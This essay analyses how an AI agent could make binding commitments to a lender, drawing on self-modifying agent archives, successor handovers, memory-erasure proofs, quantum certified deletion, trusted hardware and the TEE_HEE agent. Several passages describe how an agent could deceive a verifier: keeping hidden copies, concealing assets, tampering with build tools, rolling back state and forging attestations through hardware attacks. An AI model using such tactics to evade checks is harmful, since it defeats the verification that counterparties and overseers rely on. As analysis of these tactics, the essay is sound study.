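Current self-modifying systems often keep their old versions openly because doing so makes the systems work better. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that improves by rewriting its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each new version on programming tasks instead.

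The system starts with a single agent in an archive. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, and that agent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. If the resulting agent runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive and keeps the parent. The system favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance of selection.

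Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. A variant that always built on its most recent version did worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is because an old agent that looks mediocre can much later become the starting point for a better one.

Suppose that the fortieth agent in such a system adds a rule to repay B. The earlier agents in the archive have no such rule, and in the next round the system may develop the twelfth agent instead. The fortieth agent can't prevent this, because the rules for keeping the archive and choosing from it are outside the code it can edit. B would have to ask the people who run the system to delete the archive. They would have reason to refuse, since they would lose good starting points and the record of how the system has changed itself, which Zhang and colleagues value for safety.

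*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, so an old agent with successful descendants is worth keeping even if its own score is poor. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that Gödel Agent, like Hyperagents, can edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. An agent with enough control over that procedure might be able to delete its predecessors to reassure a lender, but it could also use that control to keep one secretly.

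Copying such an agent takes little skill. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could run commands on its computer, and one command can copy a folder of code. But the agent relied on a language model that ran on the model developer's servers, so a copy would still have needed access to that model.

### Building the successor in front of the lender

If B can't rule out a copy, it can try to leave nothing for a copy to take. Tim Freeman proposed a procedure for doing this, and Wei Dai developed it further in 2009.

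1. A and B agree on the code for a new agent, A′.
2. They build A′ together, using a process that both of them monitor.
3. Both see that A′ runs the agreed code.
4. A gives all its resources to A′ and shuts down.

B then lends to A′. B doesn't have to trust A's claim about what code A′ runs, because B watched the code being installed. The code can leave out any means of editing itself, but trusted hardware must also stop outsiders from editing it.

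After the handover, only A′ must have control. If A tells A′ the password to its bank account, a copy of A that remembers the password can still log in. A′ therefore has to choose a new password that A never sees, and the bank has to cancel the old one.

Let c be the probability that a copy of the old A survives, and s the probability that a surviving copy could take the money. If A′ is reliable, the risk of losing the loan is c × s, and B's expected result is 5 − 15cs.

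| Chance that a copy survives (c) | Chance that it could take the money (s) | B's risk | B's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | −8.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 3.65 |

B is better off with a copy that very probably exists but can seldom reach the account than with one that is unlikely to exist but could empty the account at will. The handover also gives A less reason to keep a copy, because a copy that controls nothing doesn't benefit from the loan.

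This works well for a loan because A promised to deliver something, and B only needs A′ to control it. A promise to refrain from something is harder to secure. Suppose A had promised not to compete with B's business for a year. A copy of the old A could break this promise with a rented computer and a few customers, even if A′ held everything that A had owned. Giving A′ a trade secret also doesn't take it away from the copy, as transferring an account would. For promises of this kind, B still needs to know whether a copy exists.

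Freeman's procedure is also better suited to promises than to threats, because it needs the other side's help. B has a reason to watch the construction of an agent that will repay it, but the target of a threat has no reason to spend time and money confirming that the threat will be carried out. A threatener would do better with a device so simple that the target understands it at a glance.

### A joint successor

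In the mailing-list message *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared cooperation between AIs to cooperation between companies. Two companies can trade, but they then bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because one side knows more than the other. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these costs but makes it harder to get managers to act in the owners' interest. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs, since they could create a third AI to act for both of them.

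Two AIs, A and B, could merge using Freeman's procedure. They agree on the code for a joint successor, J, and watch each other build it. Both then hand over their resources to J and shut down. Dai conjectured that two AIs could achieve the same cooperation by merging as by knowing each other's code for certain. In either case, they could enforce an agreement without a court.

A and B would still have to agree on a plan for J. The trade in the loan example creates a gain of 20 units, and J could give B 1, 5 or 19 of them. Suppose A and B each name a plan, and J carries it out only if the two match. Then any division that leaves each of them at least as well off as it could make itself alone can be an equilibrium, so the ability to merge doesn't determine which division they choose.

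The order of the handovers also matters. Suppose A can turn 10 units into 30 in a workshop, and J's task is to put B's 10 units into the workshop and divide the proceeds. If B hands over its money first, and J sends it to the workshop while A still owns the workshop, A can keep all 30 units. B is then no safer than if it had lent to the unmodified A.

Dai's solution is a fallback rule in J's code. J carries out the joint plan only if both parties have handed over their resources. If only one has, J does exactly what that party would have done by itself.

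| Who hands over | What J does | A ends with | B's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Invests the 10 units and divides the 30 equally | 15 | +5 |
| Only A | Runs the workshop as A would have done alone | 0 | 0 |
| Only B | Keeps the 10 units for B's purposes | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Neither party can lose by handing over first, and both gain if the other follows. The fallback rule works even for things the parties can't divide, such as a licence. If their resources are divisible, they could instead transfer them a little at a time, each waiting for the other's next instalment, so that neither ever risks much.

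However, this rule means that J must contain A's old goals, or something close to them, because otherwise it couldn't do what A would have done alone. A and B have therefore agreed to keep a copy of the old A's way of deciding inside J. B has to check that A can't trigger the fallback dishonestly. If A could make J believe that B's 10 units had never arrived, J would act for A alone while holding B's money.

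B also has to ask whether A handed over everything it had. Suppose A secretly kept 50 units for a hidden copy. The joint plan would still give B its 5 units, but the two would have bargained on a false account of what A owned. The copy could also use the 50 units to work against J.

### What the old agent may have arranged beforehand

B learns about A′ and what happens from then on by watching the construction, but not what A did earlier. An agent can secretly change something in its surroundings before it makes itself easy to inspect, and the other side would need a lot of resources to make sure that it hasn't.

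Suppose that a month before the handover, A signed a contract giving another agent, C, the first 30 units that A or any successor earns. In return, C agreed to pay A's owner 25 units. B then inspects A′, finds nothing wrong with it and lends. A′ would repay if it could, but C has the earlier claim and takes the money. The contract prevents B from being repaid, as a copy of the old A would have, even if no copy remains.

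A might also have tampered with the tools that it and B use to build A′, so that they display the agreed code but install something else. If B brings its own tools, A faces the same risk. A and B could build A′ in a neutral place, where both have equally little control over the surroundings, but someone would have to provide it.

The danger grows if A is much more capable than B, since A may see a loophole in the agreed code that B misses. But B only has to make deception use up more than the 15 units A would gain from it, which doesn't require matching A's ingenuity. Few elaborate schemes are worth carrying out for so small a gain. This protection weakens as the stakes rise. If the loser of a deal might lose everything, the other side could profit even from a deception that takes a great deal of resources.

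Some doubts about Freeman's procedure are practical. Dai acknowledged that he was assuming that the necessary technology exists. Engineers can measure the signals in a simple processor and work out what program it is running, but nobody could realistically do this for the many chips that run a large AI. A could shrink itself to fit on a single chip in an isolated box, and B could refuse to deal with A unless it did. But A might not be able to shrink that far and still do the work that turns 10 units into 30.

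### Filling a memory to prove that it is empty

A simpler problem is to show that one particular machine holds nothing left over from the old A. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposes a method for cheap devices, such as wireless sensors, that malicious software can infect. The method fills a device's memory so completely that no malicious code can remain, rather than searching for the code.

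The protocol has two parties, a verifier and a device whose writable memory holds n bits.

1. The verifier sends n random bits, and the device writes them over its entire memory.
2. Once all the bits have arrived, the device sends them back.
3. If they match, the verifier sends the new code.
4. The device confirms that it has received the code.

Suppose a device has 20 bits of memory, and A tries to keep 3 bits of its old code there. This leaves room for only 17 of the verifier's bits, so A has to guess the other 3, with a 1/8 chance of getting them all right. A can't save space by compressing the verifier's bits, because they are random. In general, a device that keeps b old bits passes with a probability of at most 1/2ᵇ, which is about one in a billion for 30 bits. The verifier must send all its bits before asking for any back, because a device that could return each bit as it arrived would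 pass without storing anything.

*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) turns this idea into a definition. A protocol achieves secure erasure if, at some point in every successful run, the verifier and the device hold the same data, and that data is as large as the device's writable memory.

Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik looked for a shorter reply. An ordinary hash, a short fingerprint computed from all the data, wouldn't be enough, because the device could compute it while the bits were arriving and throw each bit away after using it. So they chose a fingerprint that depends on a secret key, and used the last bits of the transmission as the key. The device can't start the calculation until the key arrives, and by then it must have stored everything else.

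They also considered checking only part of the memory. In their example, a sensor has 640 kilobytes of memory in 5,120 blocks of 128 bytes, and the verifier checks 512 blocks at random. If the device has failed to store m of the d blocks and the verifier checks t of them, the probability of detection is

1 − (1 − m/d)ᵗ.

Perito and Tsudik give the detection probability for 51 missing blocks as 99.94%, but the formula yields about 99.4%. The bigger concern for B is that a hidden copy can be very small. If A needs only a short instruction to delete its repayment rule, that instruction might fit into a single block. The formula then gives a detection probability of only about 9.5%, so B should insist on a check of the whole memory.

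A full check was feasible on the test sensor, which had 644 kilobytes of memory. Sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and computing the reply took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the method. An AI needs far more memory, but the sending time grows only in proportion to the amount of memory. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, B could fill a terabyte in a little over 13 minutes.

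B could use this time to install A′. Encrypted code looks random to anyone without the key, so Perito and Tsudik suggested filling the memory with an encrypted version of the new code instead of random bits. Once the device passes the test, the verifier sends the key, and the device decrypts the code in place.

### What the proof takes for granted

The argument holds only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has. If B believes A's machine has 640 kilobytes but A has secretly added a 64-kilobyte chip, A can move its old code there and pass every time. Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has changed the hardware, and note that no software test can work in general if someone has. Their method also needs a small read-only memory for the programs that receive and return the data.

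The device needs working memory to run those programs, and the verifier can't fill this part with random bits. In their versions it took up 200 to 274 bytes, enough to hold a short instruction. Their remedy is to have the device include its working memory's contents in the reply, since the verifier can calculate what they should be.

These erasure protocols also assume that the device gets no outside help. Otherwise, a second machine could store the random bits and compute the reply while the device kept its old code. Perito and Tsudik suggested that the verifier could jam the device's radio link to other machines. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), every software-based erasure protocol up to 2019 relied on such isolation.

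Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, showed that isolation isn't necessary by developing three protocols and proving them secure even when the device has an outside accomplice. One way to defeat a distant accomplice is to ask the device many quick questions about its memory contents and set a deadline for each answer. Nothing travels faster than light, so consulting a machine 150 metres away adds at least a millionth of a second to each answer. If the deadline is tight enough, the device can meet it only if it has the data itself.

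Even so, the accomplice can keep the old A. The protocols of Bursuc and colleagues prevent the accomplice from helping the device pass the test, but they don't test the accomplice's own memory. B would need to test every machine A could have sent a copy to, and an agent that has been online could have sent one almost anywhere. An erasure proof is most useful to B as a step in Freeman's procedure. If A and B want to build A′ on A's existing machine, B can first use the proof to make sure that nothing of the old A remains there.

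### Deletion certificates from quantum physics

A copy of ordinary data works as well as the original, and *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) notes that nothing can stop an untrusted device from making as many copies as it likes. But the laws of physics don't in general allow anyone to copy quantum states. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, used this fact to let someone prove that they have deleted an encrypted message.

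They compare the task to returning a locked safe. If Alice gives Bob a locked safe without the key, and Bob gives it back unopened, she knows he can't read the contents even if he finds the key later. She can't be sure of this with an encrypted file, because Bob can return it and keep a copy to open when he gets the key.

Their scheme stores bits in qubits, their quantum counterparts. Alice can store a 0 or a 1 in a qubit in either of two ways, called the computational basis and the Hadamard basis. Bob can read the bit if he measures the qubit in the basis she used, but measuring it in the other basis gives him a random result and destroys the bit.

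Suppose Alice sends Bob six qubits containing random bits, three encoded in the computational basis and three in the Hadamard basis, without telling him which are which. She uses the three computational bits to scramble her message and sends him the scrambled message too. To delete it, Bob measures all six qubits in the Hadamard basis and reports the results. Alice checks the results for the three Hadamard qubits against the bits she encoded in them. If Bob has measured every qubit in the Hadamard basis, these match, and his measurements have destroyed the bits he would need to unscramble the message.

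If Bob instead measures everything in the computational basis to save those bits, his results for the three Hadamard qubits are random, and he passes Alice's check with probability 1/8. With 100 Hadamard qubits, this way of cheating would almost never succeed. The full scheme also protects against attempts to keep partial information, and it tolerates some noise in the equipment.

Alice must wait for Bob's certificate before she reveals the key. With both the key and the untouched qubits, Bob could read the message without disturbing the qubits and still delete them afterwards. Broadbent and Islam build this order into their definition of security. Bob receives an encryption of either the real message or a row of zeros and produces a certificate. He gets the key only after that, and then guesses which one he had. The scheme is secure if the chance that Alice accepts the certificate and Bob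 answers "real" is almost the same in both cases.

Current laboratories can carry out the protocol, because Alice only needs to prepare single qubits and Bob only needs to measure them. *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (2023) reports an experiment that did this with photons. Broadbent and Islam hoped for certificates that people other than the sender could check, so that one deletion could reassure many lenders. *Publicly-Verifiable Deletion via Target-Collapsing Functions* (2023) addresses that problem.

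None of this helps B with A's old code, because that code has always been an ordinary file. A could encode the file in qubits and delete them in front of B, and the certificate would be genuine. It would show that A can no longer recover the file from those qubits, but A could still have a copy on a disk. Certified deletion works only if Bob never had the message in readable form, but A must have had its code in a form that its computer could run.

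Ordinary records can limit the guarantee of deletion even when the encrypted data are quantum. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) studies a user who uploads data to a quantum server by exchanging only ordinary messages with it. The server can keep those messages, and it cannot prove that it has deleted them. Because the messages determine the quantum state that the server prepared, a server with unlimited computing power could probably recover the data after deletion. The protection therefore has to depend on limits to the server's computing power.

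*Revocable Quantum Digital Signatures* (2023) describes secure software leasing, an idea by Ananth and La Placa in which a user who returns a quantum program, and whose return passes a check, can no longer run it. If the old A had only ever existed as a leased program of this kind, its owner could take it back and B could rely on it being gone. But today's AI agents run on ordinary computers, from files that anyone with access can copy.

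Broadbent and Islam give a loan as an example of a use. Bob lends Alice money, and she agrees to repay it with 15% interest at a fixed time unless he recalls the loan earlier. She sends him an encrypted cheque and sets her computer to send him the key at that time. If Bob recalls the loan, he sends her the deletion certificate, and she knows that he can never cash the cheque. The certificate binds only Bob, who has never been able to read the cheque. Alice can still reprogram her computer so that it never sends the key.

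## An AI agent sealed inside trusted hardware

Alice could bind herself to send the key if her computer ran the sending program somewhere she couldn't change it. Many server processors now offer something close to this, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). It isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. Companies mostly use TEEs to process sensitive data on rented computers. An AI agent could commit itself by running inside one, because its owner could no longer edit its code or read its passwords.

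### How a lender can check what is running

Suppose A's owner runs A in a TEE. The processor encrypts A's memory and stops other programs from altering it. As it loads A, it computes a hash of A's code, called the measurement, which changes if even one character of the code does. The processor then signs a statement containing the measurement, using a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. This signed statement is called an attestation. B can hash A's published code, compare the result with the measurement, and check the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

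The hardware can also create keys that it gives only to code with a particular measurement. Suppose the 30 units are in an account that opens only with such a key. If A's owner deletes the repayment rule, the measurement changes and the altered A can't open the account. A can therefore no longer pass an inspection at noon, change itself back before one o'clock, and still use the money. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes a similar check in the account itself. A program on a blockchain holds the agent's money and can require an attestation with each payment, so a modified agent can't pass itself off as the original.

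B can confirm from a matching measurement which code is running, but still has to work out what the code will do. For example, A might contain a line that pays everything to its owner when it receives a certain password. If A is a neural network, the measurement can show that its weights haven't changed since B tested them, but not how A will behave in situations B never tested.

### Keeping old versions from coming back

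Encryption alone doesn't prevent a rollback attack, in which A's owner restores an earlier state of A. Suppose A saves its records to an ordinary disk every evening, encrypted so that only A's own code can read them. A borrows from B on Tuesday and records the debt. The owner then shuts down the machine, replaces Tuesday's file with Monday's and restarts it. Monday's file is genuine and A's code hasn't changed, but A now has no record of the debt.

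The usual defence is a monotonic counter, which the hardware can raise but never lower or reset. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes a method in which a program raises the counter each time it saves its state and stores the new number with that state. After a restart, the program compares the stored number with the counter. If the saved state has the number 6 and the counter is at 7, the state is out of date.

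A counter can also stop the owner from running two copies of A with the same keys. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes the system PALÆMON, which starts only if the version number in its database equals the counter, then raises the counter before accepting any request. If both numbers are 7, the first copy starts and raises the counter to 8. A second copy started from the same data finds 7 in the database and 8 on the counter, so it exits.

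B may still go unpaid if A can only detect rollbacks. *Rollbaccine* (2025) points out that a program with only rollback detection will never run on old data, but may be unable to continue if it has lost its recent data. A's owner therefore can't make A run without its record of the debt, but can still stop A from paying it. The paper contrasts detection with rollback resistance, in which the program recovers enough of the lost data to continue.

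Counters can also cause problems for an honest borrower. If the machine crashes after A has raised the counter but before A has saved the new number, A can't tell the crash from an attack. Each counter normally belongs to one machine, so moving A to another requires help from a trusted party. According to *CRISP* (2024), the counters in some Intel processors were too slow and too limited to be practical, and those in the security chips called Trusted Platform Modules wear out quickly. Counters in some flash storage last much longer.

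Even a counter that works perfectly can allow an authorized reversion. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) presents a system that deliberately does so. Nobody can pass off an old state as the current one, but someone with permission can restore the old state under a new, higher number. Monday's A could then return as number 8, so B needs to know who can give that permission.

Fuses can protect A's software in a similar way. These fuses are tiny parts of a chip that the chip can burn once and never restore. Manufacturers can use a row of them to record the oldest software version that a chip may load. If version 4 of A contains the repayment rule, burning four fuses prevents the chip from loading version 3.

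However, whoever signs A's updates could sign a version 5 without the repayment rule. To prevent this, the key to A's account has to depend on the exact code of version 4, not just on a valid signature. No update could then open the account, even one that corrected a mistake in the rule.

### An agent with its own social media account

In October 2024, members of Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, put an AI agent called TEE_HEE in an Intel TEE and gave it control of an account on X, formerly Twitter. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* explains that people who run an AI's account can normally post as the AI. They can promise to forget the password, but nobody can verify that they have.

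The developers therefore had the software replace the passwords they knew with new ones they never saw.

1. They gave it the password to an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one generated inside the TEE.
2. It logged in to X, changed that password as well, and linked the X account to the email address it now controlled.
3. It removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions, which might have let the developers back in.
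4. It generated an attestation that included the name of the X account.

The email account mattered because anyone who could read its messages could have reset the X password. The agent also had an Ethereum wallet, which was simpler to arrange because whoever has a wallet's private key controls the money, and the software generated that key inside the TEE. Once the software had taken over the accounts, the agent posted every 30 minutes.

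The attestation was the outsiders' main evidence. The software produced it immediately after changing the password, so an attestation with that account name could come only from a program that had already taken control of the account. Anyone could read the published code, compute its measurement and compare it with the one in the attestation.

According to Phala, which makes the hosting software that TEE_HEE ran on, outsiders still had to confirm that the chip was genuine and that the operating system had no back door and loaded only the published program. One of the files they needed contained secret keys, so the developers couldn't publish it. Phala showed how a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement about data without revealing the data, could establish that this file named the right program. Outsiders could inspect the finished operating system, but they couldn't yet fully reproduce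 it from its source code.

The lock lasted seven days. After that, the program would print the passwords to a log so that the developers could recover the account or give it to another AI. Until then, the developers could not log in to the machine or alter the agent, but Nous Research acknowledged that they could "simply pull the power plug". It also acknowledged relying on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to language models, because the model that wrote the posts ran outside the TEE.

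| Who | What they could still do |
|---|---|
| The developers | Switch off the machine, or take back the account after seven days |
| OpenRouter | Send the agent different text from what the model wrote |
| X | Suspend the account or hand it to someone else |
| The email provider | Take over the email account and use it to reset the password on X |

The last two rows follow from these companies running the accounts on their own computers, where the TEE gave no protection. Developers can now close the gap in the second row by running the model in a TEE too. *Conditional Recall* cites tests in which this kind of protection on Nvidia's Hopper processors affected performance by no more than 7%.

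TEE_HEE's arrangement would have suited a lender who needed repayment within five days. On a ten-day loan, the owner could have waited until the seventh day, recovered the password and emptied the account. The release date was in the public code, so a careful lender could have found it. Without a release date, the developers could never have recovered the account if the agent had malfunctioned.

Other developers went further with Spore.fun, launched in 2024. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), its agents have their own wallets, pay for their computing by issuing digital tokens, and create successor agents. Researchers who observed Spore.fun found that the descendants behaved differently from one another. A lender to one of these agents would need to know whether its successors inherit its debt as well as its money.

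### Committing to forget

An agent in a TEE can delete information and prove that its code does so, whereas the TEE_HEE developers couldn't make themselves forget a password. In *Conditional Recall*, Christoph Schlegel and Xinyuan Sun study what an agent can gain from deleting information this way.

Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have done and seen. Schlegel and Sun add a fictional "pill X", which a player can take once before making a move. After taking it, the player can no longer tell apart certain situations that it could before. The player still remembers taking the pill but can't recover what it forgot. The other players see the player take the pill, so they can respond. The pill has no direct effect on anyone's payoff.

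In one of the games, based on an example by Wei Dai, a shopkeeper sells to the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is the same each day. The shopkeeper knows only that this limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and has so much stock that a sale costs nothing.

A seller who remembers the customer charges 0.3 on the first day. If the customer buys, the seller infers that his limit is high and charges 0.6 on the second day. Otherwise the price stays at 0.3. A customer whose limit is below 0.6 gains no more by buying on the first day than by waiting, and in the equilibrium he waits. A seller who forgets the customer overnight learns nothing from the first sale and charges 0.5 on both days, so the customer has no reason to hide his limit.

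| Customer's limit | Income if the seller remembers | Income if the seller forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Above 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |

On average, the seller earns 0.45 by remembering and 0.5 by forgetting. (The paper's sum for 0.45 swaps two probabilities, but the total is right.) Forgetting has the same effect here as a binding promise not to raise the price. Like the house buyer's bet, it helps the party that commits at the other's expense. The customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, so he loses more than the seller gains.

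A borrower could use the same ability to forget how to reverse a change to its code. Suppose changing A's code requires a password that exists only inside the TEE. If A deletes the password, neither A nor its owner can use it again unless the owner restores a state saved before the deletion. This kind of forgetting therefore depends on protection against rollback. It also fails if the information exists anywhere else. For example, a shop's AI may forget a customer while the shop's bank keeps a record of the payment.

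### Why quantum physics does not replace the hardware

*Conditional Recall* connects forgetting to one-time programs, which can run only once. It says that quantum mechanics makes them achievable in theory, citing *Quantum one-time programs* (Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila, 2012). But the result in that paper also requires special hardware.

According to *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024), Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila proved that no quantum one-time version of a deterministic program can exist without such hardware. A deterministic program has only one possible output for each input, so measuring the output doesn't disturb the quantum state. A user can therefore read the output, run the computation backward to recover the original program, and run it again on another input. The proof also covers randomized programs, except those that a user could essentially learn in full from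 one run. The 2024 paper looks for weaker definitions that some randomized programs might still meet.

Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila showed how to build quantum one-time programs from devices called one-time memories. *Security in Quantum Cryptography* (2021), a review, describes a one-time memory as a device that holds two pieces of data and destroys itself after producing an output. Someone would still have to make the device and persuade B that it works. *Conditional Recall* says that practical one-time programs require TEEs.

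### What an attestation leaves out

An attestation covers one program on one machine, so it can't show that nobody copied A before sealing it. TEE_HEE's code was public, and anyone could have started another agent like it. But a copy wouldn't have had the passwords, because they had never existed outside the TEE. As in Freeman's procedure for building a successor, B is safer if there is nothing a copy of A could take.

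An attestation also doesn't oblige the owner to keep the machine running. In the loan example, the owner gains little by switching A off. If the key to the account exists only inside the TEE, the 30 units are stuck in the account, and the owner loses A's 15 along with B's. B can reduce the remaining risk by having A place 15 units in a blockchain program that pays B on the due date even if A is no longer running. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* notes that even its programmers can't recall such a program once it is in place.

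A sealed threat is much easier to undo. If A has committed itself to retaliate against anyone who robs it, the robber can pay A's owner to switch off the machine. The owner is then like Schelling's third party, who would release the house buyer from his commitment for a modest sum.

Finally, B must assume that the manufacturer's keys are safe. In August 2024, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies claimed to have extracted two root keys for SGX, one of Intel's TEEs. The claim covered a key stored in the chip's fuses. Intel (2024) replied that the testers had physical access to machines that lacked its latest protections and weren't properly configured. Attacks published the following year worked on fully updated machines.

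### Forged attestations

In autumn 2025, academic researchers disclosed three attacks on TEEs, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, an attacker with physical access to a server attaches a device to its memory hardware. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, and that the researchers had extracted secret attestation keys from machines that still passed Intel's own checks for trustworthiness. TEE.fail affected both Intel's and AMD's TEEs. According to SecurityWeek, the stolen keys could also undermine the attestations of Nvidia's graphics processors, which run many AI models.

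Someone with such a key can sign an attestation for a program that isn't running. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview by an employee of Ritual, which is building a network on TEEs, says that the TEE.fail researchers made such an attestation with nonsensical measurements. Intel's verification procedure still gave it the highest trust rating. A's owner could likewise run a version of A that keeps the money and show B an attestation for a version that repays. B would find that the measurements matched.

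The low cost of the equipment limits what a TEE can secure when the borrower's owner has the machine. Suppose a unit is worth $1 and the $1,000 of equipment is the owner's only cost. Cheating gains one and a half times the loan, so the lock deters cheating only on loans below about $667. In practice the owner also needs skill and may risk prosecution, so the actual limit is higher. But the owner can use the same equipment against every lender, so B again has to consider A's total borrowing.

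The manufacturers don't regard these attacks as flaws that they should fix. In its response to Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel said that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with physical access. The encryption doesn't prevent such attackers from putting old data back into memory, which gives them another way to attempt a rollback. Intel did recommend a feature of its newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's later notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), didn't change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no fix either, for the same reason.

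The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that this hardware is supposed to address. His objection is especially strong in B's case. A company that rents a server may reasonably expect the data centre to keep strangers away from it, but B most needs to guard against A's owner, who may have the server at home. Phala claimed in 2024 that even hackers with physical access couldn't tamper with TEE_HEE. Phala's hosting software was later among the targets of TEE.fail.

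Intel's *TDXRay* (April 2026) responds to another attack. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German security institute CISPA and Google had found that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from a protected program by observing, for example, timing and the program's use of shared memory caches. Intel said that programmers can prevent this by following its advice on writing protected software. If such an attack revealed the password to A's account, the host could take the money without forging an attestation or changing A. B therefore has to check how carefully the developers wrote A's code, as well as what the code is meant to do.

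### Whom the lender must trust

The Ritual overview concludes that an attestation also needs a guarantee about who has the machine and how well they protect it. Without one, an attestation from a guarded data centre can look exactly like one from an attacker's garage. Large cloud companies can protect their machines with armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. Attaching a device to one of their servers would probably involve several people, any of whom might reveal it.

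Some cloud companies already sign statements that a program is running on their premises. Intel has published a standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that would let any hosting company sign a statement about the processors it controls, but according to the overview, the necessary tools aren't yet available. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to verify that a provider has a particular machine. This doesn't depend on the provider's signature, but checking processors one by one is slow. Hardware that could withstand attacks by its owner is still years away.

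A commenter on the overview asked whether this meant that TEEs don't work and everyone should trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that the hardware fails when an attacker has physical possession of the machine, which a well-guarded data centre prevents. The author conceded that governments remain a problem. A US national security letter can require a cloud company to hand over records and forbid it to tell the customer. The author also speculates in the overview that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of their processors, which a government could demand too.

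B must therefore trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machine, and neither should profit if A cheats. Of the four ways to stop the regress of commitment, a TEE seems to offer the physical loss of the ability to revert, but B still depends on an outside authority. If A's owner also runs the data centre, the TEE gives B little extra protection.

B could spread this trust across several companies by having each run A on a separate machine. If they all run the same program, a single honest company can expose a false result. But this makes a password harder to protect, because it could leak from any company that has it. A and B could split the password so that no company has all of it, but the machines would then have to cooperate on each payment, which makes the system slower and more expensive.

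## Making a change to a neural network's weights permanent

Trusted hardware can stop A's owner from retraining the copy of A inside the sealed machine, but not copies stored elsewhere. If the owner has another copy, or if B doesn't trust the hardware, the commitment depends on how hard it is to remove the new behaviour by further training.

In ordinary code, a repayment rule is a line in a file, and B can check who can write to that file. A neural network has no such line, because what it learns is spread over many weights, and nobody knows which of them to freeze to keep A repaying. The owner can undo the change without knowing which weights matter, because further training on examples of not repaying will adjust them automatically.

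The closest research concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The developers want their safeguards to survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Researchers measure how hard a safeguard is to reverse by how much fine-tuning it takes to bring back what the developers removed.

### Suppressing knowledge from the start

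The most durable results of 2026 come from changing pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.03 billion weights.

1. A classifier ranked the training documents by medical content, and the researchers removed the most medical ones, which made up 20% of the text.
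2. They trained a model on the rest in the usual way.
3. After every 50 training steps, they added a step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents.
4. They fine-tuned the finished model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model that had learned from the full text.

The researchers counted the tokens (words or parts of words) that the last step required. For comparison, they tested models with filtering alone and models with filtering followed by "unlearning", which scrambles a model's internal representation of medical text after pretraining.

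| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, suppression made the knowledge about twenty times as hard to relearn as filtering alone did. But relearning it still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010% of the number used in pretraining. That fraction did not grow with model size, since the smallest model needed about 0.017%. Every method failed within the amount of fine-tuning that Glarou and Jaggi tried, and they don't claim that the trend continues in larger models or for genuinely dangerous knowledge.

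The program that adjusts a model's weights keeps running averages of its recent adjustments. In one of their side experiments, a small model seemed to know far less about medicine at the end of pretraining when the ordinary steps and the suppression steps shared these averages. Its prediction error on medical papers rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when the averages were separate. But it was no harder to retrain, because nearly all of the extra error disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. B therefore can't judge from A's current behaviour how hard it would be to change A back.

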